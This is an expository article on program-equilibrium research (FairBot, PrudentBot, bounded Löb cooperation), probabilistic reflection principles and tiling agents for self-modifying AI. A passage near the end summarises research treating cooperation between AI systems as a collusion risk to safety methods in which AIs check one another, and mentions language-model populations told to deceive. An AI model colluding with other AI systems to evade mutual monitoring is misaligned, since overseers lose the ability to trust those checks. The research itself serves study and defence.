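- **Punishment for good play.** If two modal agents ever behave differently towards a modal opponent, some third modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other. For example, TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot.
- **Disguise.** JustBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with *FairBot*. A program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact code can exploit it, but no modal agent can, because modal agents cannot tell JustBot from FairBot.
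- **Limited foresight.** There is a series of FairBot variants that cooperate only in increasingly strong theories. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with the later variants.

A commenter on LaVictoire's post added another example, UnfairBot, which cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X defects against UnfairBot. No modal agent can get both FairBot and UnfairBot to cooperate. It would have to provably cooperate with FairBot and provably defect against UnfairBot, so it would have to make those moves at every level. But at level 0 every box holds, so a modal agent makes the same move against everyone.

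The authors thought PrudentBot was good enough against the opponents it was likely to meet, because programs like TrollBot are unlikely to arise naturally. They had no formal version of this argument.

### Objections in 2013

One commenter asked how well a real PrudentBot would work, given the computation needed to search for proofs. LaVictoire replied that modal agents could recognise each other and use the quick level-by-level method, but that a program searching through proofs would always run out of time in the tournament then running on LessWrong. Another suggestion in the thread was that each program include a proof about its own behaviour. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and the programmer would have to find it only once. This would help with opponents whose programmers want them to be understood, although a proof of cooperation still has to cover how the program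 responds to the particular opponent reading it.

A second objection was that strangers rarely have reliable access to each other's source code, and that most real cooperation depends on kinship, repeated dealings or reputation. The reply was that software is different because someone who receives a program can inspect it and run it on their own machine. The critic answered that people already use reputation and sandboxes (restricted environments for running untrusted programs) for this purpose, and that the hardware or compiler could hide malicious behaviour.

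The third objection concerned populations of programs that reproduce according to their scores. In a population of FairBots, a mutant that always cooperates (a CooperateBot) scores as well as everyone else, so such mutants can spread by chance. DefectBots can then exploit them until the whole population defects. Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves avoid this by defecting against every mutant immediately. PrudentBots defect against CooperateBots, but a population of PrudentBots can first drift into FairBots, which score equally well among them. Nobody replied to this argument. Another commenter noted that PrudentBot beats FairBot while CooperateBots are present, but that advantage disappears once the CooperateBots have died out.

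### Programs with limited time

In their 2014 workshop paper, LaVictoire and colleagues asked whether their results mean that sufficiently intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and answered "no, not yet". They explained that the results assume a perfectly reliable exchange of code and that the computations may be intractable. They had shown only that such cooperation was possible, and their proofs concerned idealised programs that can determine whether a proof of any length exists.

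Andrew Critch, another of the April participants, dealt with the unlimited proofs. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, considers a FairBot that checks only proofs of up to k symbols. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two such programs would do, and every one of them either expected defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. The answer follows from a new version of Löb's theorem. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f be a computable function that grows sufficiently faster than the logarithm of k:

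**If the theory proves that, for every k, "p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols" implies p(k), then it proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.**

Here p(k) is the statement that the FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy, and f(k) is k. The programs' design guarantees the "if" part, so they cooperate whenever k is large enough. The searches find a proof within their limit because the proof is a general argument about all large k, not a step-by-step simulation of one program by the other. Applying it to a particular k adds only about as many symbols as it takes to write k down.

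Critch extended this to differently written programs with different limits on proof length, provided each program's limit is higher when its opponent's code is longer. These programs always finish, but the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with proof length, so trying them all remains impractical. A revised version of Critch's paper appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019.

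### Do different robust programs cooperate with one another?

Researchers have since designed other programs that can cooperate without needing their opponents to be exact copies. One avoids endless simulation by cooperating immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise running its opponent and copying the result. Two such programs eventually stop simulating each other, and both cooperate. Another program cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's.

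In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) proved that FairBot, a modified PrudentBot and these two programs all cooperate with one another. PrudentBot needs the modification because the simulating program cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. The modified version only requires its opponent to defect against DefectBot with at least a set probability, which can be no higher than 1−ε.

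This is good evidence that the programs are robust, but robustness has no agreed definition. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan 2026), Oesterheld said that a game theorist had found it strange that papers on the subject didn't define the term. The intuition is that harmless differences between programs should not destroy cooperation, but it is unclear which differences count as harmless.

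Cruder methods have mostly done better in tournaments. Oesterheld recalled that many entries in an early LessWrong contest searched the opponent's code for particular words. The winner, as far as Oesterheld remembered, contained such words but defected anyway. Filan, who had entered a later contest that limited program length and running time, thought simple text checks were better than nothing there.

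### Language models as players

Language models can also read an opponent's code and estimate what it will do without proving it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses them as approximate interpreters of other players' programs.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models understand such code. They asked models to predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the names of the strategies, and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

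They then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other, revising them after each of ten matches. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first match and much less later. The models still studied the opponent's previous program before writing a new one. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they moved towards simple strategies that reciprocate cooperation. In a simulation of evolution, populations told to cooperate and populations told to deceive were both stable in that game. In a second game, about collecting coins, models told only to maximise their score took over the population.

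These experiments show that models can use each other's code, but they do not test the kind of cooperation FairBot achieves. The games had repeated rounds, which allow cooperation without code-reading, and the researchers did not use formal verification.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) used Lean, a system for computer-checked mathematics, to check the theory of programs that search for proofs of limited length. Earlier in 2026, a project by Berns had done the same for the original modal agents, which have no such limit.

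Duclaux and colleagues also solved the open problem of what happens when FairBot, with a limit on proof length, plays a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other. In their proof system, the swap also turns every proof into another of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. FairBot cannot be exploited, so it defects and the other program cooperates.

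Their paper treats cooperation as a possible danger, because some safety methods rely on AI systems to check one another, and systems that can predict each other might collude instead. The researchers gave each program only partial information about its opponent. They proved that if both players can change their programs' moves without changing what the opponent observes, the only stable outcomes in which neither player randomises are those of the ordinary game. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, this means both defect. In their experiments, giving the programs more information about each other led to more cooperation.

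## Reasoning with probabilities about one's own beliefs

The repairs in the tiling paper are attempts to get around Löb's theorem while still relying on proof. The result that the four November participants brought back to Berkeley in April 2013 replaces proof with probability. It starts from a limit that Alfred Tarski published in 1936, which is closely related to Gödel's and Löb's theorems.

Tarski showed that no consistent theory of the usual kind can define truth for its own statements. Suppose a theory had a formula "True" and proved "True('φ') if and only if φ" for every sentence φ, where 'φ' stands for φ's code number. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true". The theory would prove that this sentence is true exactly when it is not, which is a contradiction. Christiano hoped to avoid the paradox by using probabilities, which can take any value between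 0 and 1.

### Knowing one's probabilities to within a margin

Let P(φ) be the probability that a system assigns to φ. The system's language also contains a symbol for P, so the system can have beliefs about its own probabilities. One might want it to be certain of the exact value of each one, but that leads back to contradiction. Christiano's principle asks for slightly less:

**If a < P(φ) < b, then the system assigns probability 1 to "a < P('φ') < b".**

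A system that gives φ a probability of 0.7 is therefore certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.6999 and 0.7001, but it need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7.

Yudkowsky's example in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* is the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". Call it G.

1. Suppose P(G) is below 0.3. By the principle, the system is certain that its probability for G is below 0.3. That is what G states, so P(G) is 1, which contradicts the supposition.
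2. Suppose P(G) is above 0.3. The system is then certain that G is false, so P(G) is 0, which is another contradiction.
3. So P(G) is exactly 0.3.

If the system were certain of this exact value, it would be certain that G is false, and P(G) would be 0 again. Instead, it assigns a 30% probability to P(G) being a tiny amount below 0.3 and a 70% probability to P(G) not being below 0.3. It is still certain that P(G) is between 0.2999 and 0.3001.

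A drawback of the margin is that, by the same reasoning, the system must assign probability 1 to the sentence "you are less than certain of this statement". The sentence is then false, because the system is certain of it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post described a general pattern in which the system accepts slightly too many "greater than" statements, and said they should be read as "greater than or equal to".

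The proof that suitable probabilities exist uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The proof maps each assignment of probabilities to the set of assignments that give probability 1 to the true inequalities about the original assignment. An assignment that belongs to its own set satisfies the reflection principle. The theorem guarantees that at least one such assignment exists but gives no algorithm for finding one.

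MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. A reader soon noticed that the main theorem was trivial as stated, because it applied the principle only to sentences that do not mention P, and a system could satisfy that by giving every such sentence a probability of 0 or 1. The mistake was only in the statement; the proof also covered sentences like G, which rule out such assignments.

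### What April added

It is hard to find out how the April participants improved the principle. MIRI's list of workshops, which runs to July 2018, still describes this progress as "being written up". The November paper went through another draft in June 2013, which may include the improvement. Christiano presented the work at Harvard that October, and MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013) credits a series of workshops with developing it.

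On 26 April, two days after the workshop ended, Stuart Armstrong published a LessWrong post about whether Löb's theorem still holds for systems that reason with probabilities. The post was based on work done at the workshop. Armstrong went through Löb's proof and replaced "φ has a proof" with "φ has a probability of at least 1−a", for a small number a.

The first two facts about □ still hold after this change, within small margins. The third, that □φ implies □□φ, holds only in a weaker form. If φ has a probability of at least 90%, the system can be nearly certain that this probability is at least 89.9%, or 89.99%, but not that it is at least 90%.

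This small loss is enough to stop the proof. Suppose the system proves "if Q has a probability of at least 85%, then Q".

1. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "if L has a probability of at least 90%, then Q".
2. Löb's argument runs much as before, but because of the weaker third fact it reaches only "if L has a probability of at least 90.1%, then Q".
3. This is not quite L, which has 90% in place of 90.1%. The gap can be as small as one likes, but it never closes.
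4. The system therefore cannot conclude L, and without L it cannot conclude Q.

Armstrong also gave a counterexample to the theorem itself, so a different proof would not work either. The system can disprove 0 = 1. If it can also prove that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, it can prove that 0 = 1 has a probability below 50%. Since this disproves the "if" part of "if 0 = 1 has a probability of at least 50%, then 0 = 1", the system can prove that whole statement. If a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem held, the system would then have to prove 0 = 1, which it does not. A system of this kind can prove that 0 = 1 is improbable, whereas PA cannot prove that 0 = 1 has no proof.

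Armstrong concluded that identical probabilistic systems could trust each other to within an arbitrarily small margin. When a reader asked what remained to be done, someone replied under the post that the problem was "pretty much done" apart from finding a P that a computer could calculate, which is a large exception. Armstrong's argument removes a reason to think such trust is impossible, but it does not describe an agent that has it.

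Quinn Maurmann's *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* (2014) came out of an attempt to prove a probabilistic version of the theorem and apply it to the sentence "this sentence is probably true", the counterpart of Henkin's sentence. PA proves Henkin's sentence, but Christiano's principle does not determine the probability of its counterpart. If "probably" means "with a probability above 50%", the reasoning used for G excludes every value except 0, 0.5 and 1.

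### From beliefs to actions

Yudkowsky had warned that the result still lacked a worked example of an agent, and readers who tried to build one soon found problems. One reader considered a sentence G equivalent to "G has a probability below 0.1", which makes P(G) equal to 0.1. An agent can choose A, which pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, or B, which always pays 5. A is worth 9 on average, so the agent should choose it.

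But the usual kind of agent judges A by the probability of G *given that it chooses A*. If it is already certain that it will choose B, Christiano's principle hardly constrains its beliefs about what happens if it chooses A. It may believe that G would then probably be true, which makes A look worth less than 5. It therefore chooses B, as it was certain it would, and this is the worse choice even though all its beliefs satisfy the principle. Another reader, who had met similar problems, thought the principle was too weak for this kind of decision theory.

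The tiling draft describes a problem that a computable P would not solve. If a parent knows that every action its child takes is safe, then whichever action the child takes is safe, but the same reasoning fails for averages. In the draft's example, an act is worth $50 if a coin lands heads and $10 if it lands tails, and its expected value is $25, so the chance of heads is 3 in 8. Suppose a parent wants at least $20 and approves a child because the child proposes only acts with an expected value above $20. If the child proposes this act only when the coin has landed tails, the parent gets $10 every time. The child's estimate is correct as an average over both outcomes, but the child's decision to propose the act is evidence about how the coin landed.

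How serious this is depends on the agent's rule for choosing, and the draft contrasts three:

- **Maximizing** means taking the best available action. A parent that maximizes has to show that its child's choice will be at least as good as every alternative, although it cannot foresee what a cleverer child will choose.
- **Satisficing** means taking any action that meets a fixed standard. Parent and child can easily share a standard, but a satisficer has no reason to prefer an excellent successor to one that barely passes.
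- **"Meliorizing"**, a name suggested at the April workshop, means taking an action that improves on what the agent would otherwise do. This requires only one comparison, and the agent can keep looking for further improvements.

None of these rules tells the parent how to allow for what it would learn from the child's choice.

Too much self-trust is also dangerous. An abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2014) describes the "procrastination paradox", in which an agent puts off an important task forever. Suppose the agent must press a button, but any day will do. It reasons that tomorrow's version of itself will follow the same rule and make sure the button gets pressed, so it waits. It reasons the same way every day and never presses the button. In the abstract's formal-logic model, simple designs either put the task off forever or cannot approve even obviously safe rewrites. Fallenstein wrote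 a short report on the paradox in probabilistic logic.

### The dispute of November 2013

In *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery* (2013), Muehlhauser asked why nobody had described a probabilistic logic of this kind until 2013, when the ideas behind it went back at least to the 1940s. The delay was, for Muehlhauser, one of several signs that theoretical research often leaves easy discoveries unmade for a long time. Muehlhauser had not attended the April workshop, but Steinhardt, Christiano and Fallenstein had, and they argued about the result in the comments.

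Steinhardt found the result interesting but thought MIRI had "oversold" it. People predict their own future behaviour well enough without worrying about Löb's theorem, and Steinhardt had yet to see why AI should be different. Computer scientists also routinely prove facts about programs, although in theory no method can do this for every program. Steinhardt thought that if MIRI expected such theorems to cause problems in practice, it should engage with the large literature suggesting otherwise.

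Christiano agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated the significance of "my result", and considered it a plausible but not obvious contribution. But he said that nobody yet had a formal account of reasoning such as "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". People do reason this way, which suggests that an account exists and makes the gap more interesting. Muehlhauser replied that the result was among the most important from MIRI's first workshops, and that citing it did not mean calling it a breakthrough in logic.

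Fallenstein answered Steinhardt's two examples separately. On human self-prediction, Fallenstein imagined a computer emulation of Steinhardt that tries to become superintelligent through billions of small changes to itself while keeping its values. If it relied on ordinary careful reasoning, the emulation would either approve a disastrous change or be too unsure to approve most changes. Fallenstein knew of no way to reach the necessary confidence except formal proof.

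Fallenstein considered program verification irrelevant. The theorems about undecidable programs show only that no method works for every program, and everyone agrees that many useful programs are easy to verify. Löb's theorem blocks one argument, that a successor is safe because it acts only on what it proves. Fallenstein admitted briefly hoping in April that getting around undecidability would be a good research direction. Christiano's system had encouraged this hope, but Christiano quickly talked Fallenstein out of it.

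Steinhardt then suggested that an AI might modify itself safely by replacing the part of its program that chooses actions only when it had a proof that the new version would eventually do better and keep doing better. It could make such proofs easy by choosing versions that are simple to analyse, for instance by grouping the possible states of the world into a finite number of classes. Fallenstein replied that MIRI's work began with the requirement of a proof for each change. The first AI in a long series cannot study the design of the millionth, so it still needs the general argument that Löb's theorem blocks.

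Fallenstein is right about the logic, and Steinhardt's method would not cover the millionth machine. But his method might cover a great many useful changes before anyone needed the general argument, and Fallenstein's reply does not show how soon that would be. They agreed that they differed on whether some kind of reasoning closer to human reasoning would avoid Löb's theorem and still be safe enough for an AI that rewrites itself. Steinhardt thought this likely, while Fallenstein thought it possible but not very likely.

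### A tiling result for expected utility

Armstrong's argument left open whether any agent that reasons with probabilities would approve of successors like itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives a first positive answer, which they present as mathematical sketches. In their terms, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it does not prefer to modify that version when given the chance.

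Agents that maximize expected utility often fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Once the agent has seen heads, it gains nothing by paying, so it refuses. But before the toss, a policy of paying on heads is worth $45 on average, so the agent would want to rewrite itself to pay.

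*Understanding Trust* therefore studies updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it is in. It pays the $10 and does not need to rewrite itself.

The first theorem concerns a version of the agent that chooses its responses to every possible situation at once. It assumes a "fair" world, in which results depend only on the agent's outward behaviour. For any plan that includes self-modification, another equally good plan produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that has settled everything in advance makes no later decisions that it would need to trust.

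Their other theorems concern an agent that makes each choice separately. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it presses red too. The second theorem simply assumes that no such traps exist, and trust follows almost at once. The third theorem replaces this with five more detailed assumptions:

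- Each self-modification changes the agent's choice in only one other situation and cannot cause further modifications.
- Forcing a choice by self-modification is worth as much as making the same choice without it.
- The agent knows that it will follow its own decision rule, though not which actions the rule will select.
- The agent expects its best choice in one situation to remain the best when combined with its best choice in another.
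- When the agent estimates how well its rule will do in the other situation, the estimate is at least as high as the value of the best action there.

The proof compares forcing a choice in the other situation with leaving that choice to the rule. Forcing it can be worth no more than the best combination of an action now and an action in the other situation. By the last two assumptions, the agent expects to do at least as well by leaving the choice to the rule. It knows that it will follow the rule anyway, so it gains nothing by modifying itself.

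As the Vingean principle requires, this agent does not have to predict its own later actions, but the last assumption comes close to making it do so. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The agent must also reason about its own expectations, and for this Demski and colleagues point to Christiano's principle, which still lacks a practical algorithm. The theorem also allows ties, so an agent could still rewrite itself when it thinks the change makes no difference.

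*Understanding Trust* uses logical induction to remove the first two weaknesses. Garrabrant and four others, including the April participants Critch and Taylor, published this method in 2016. It treats probabilities as prices in a market for bets on mathematical statements, and sets them so that no efficient trading strategy with limited losses can make unlimited profits. An algorithm can calculate these prices, and the method has good properties for reasoning about itself.

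Combining logical induction with updateless decision theory is difficult. An updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything because it has done so little computation. It is also unclear what should count as an observation for an agent whose beliefs change just because it computes for longer. In 2023 Demski and Martín Soto built a version of updateless decision theory on logical induction, but it was not very good and did not lead to a tiling theorem.

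Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's complete set of beliefs as its observation. However, a logical inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many statements at any time, and a full description of its beliefs is too large to be one of them, so they use a modified version of logical induction from unpublished work by Sam Eisenstat. They conjecture that this version and a few further conditions would be enough for a more realistic theorem, though they expect it to be "still woefully unrealistic".
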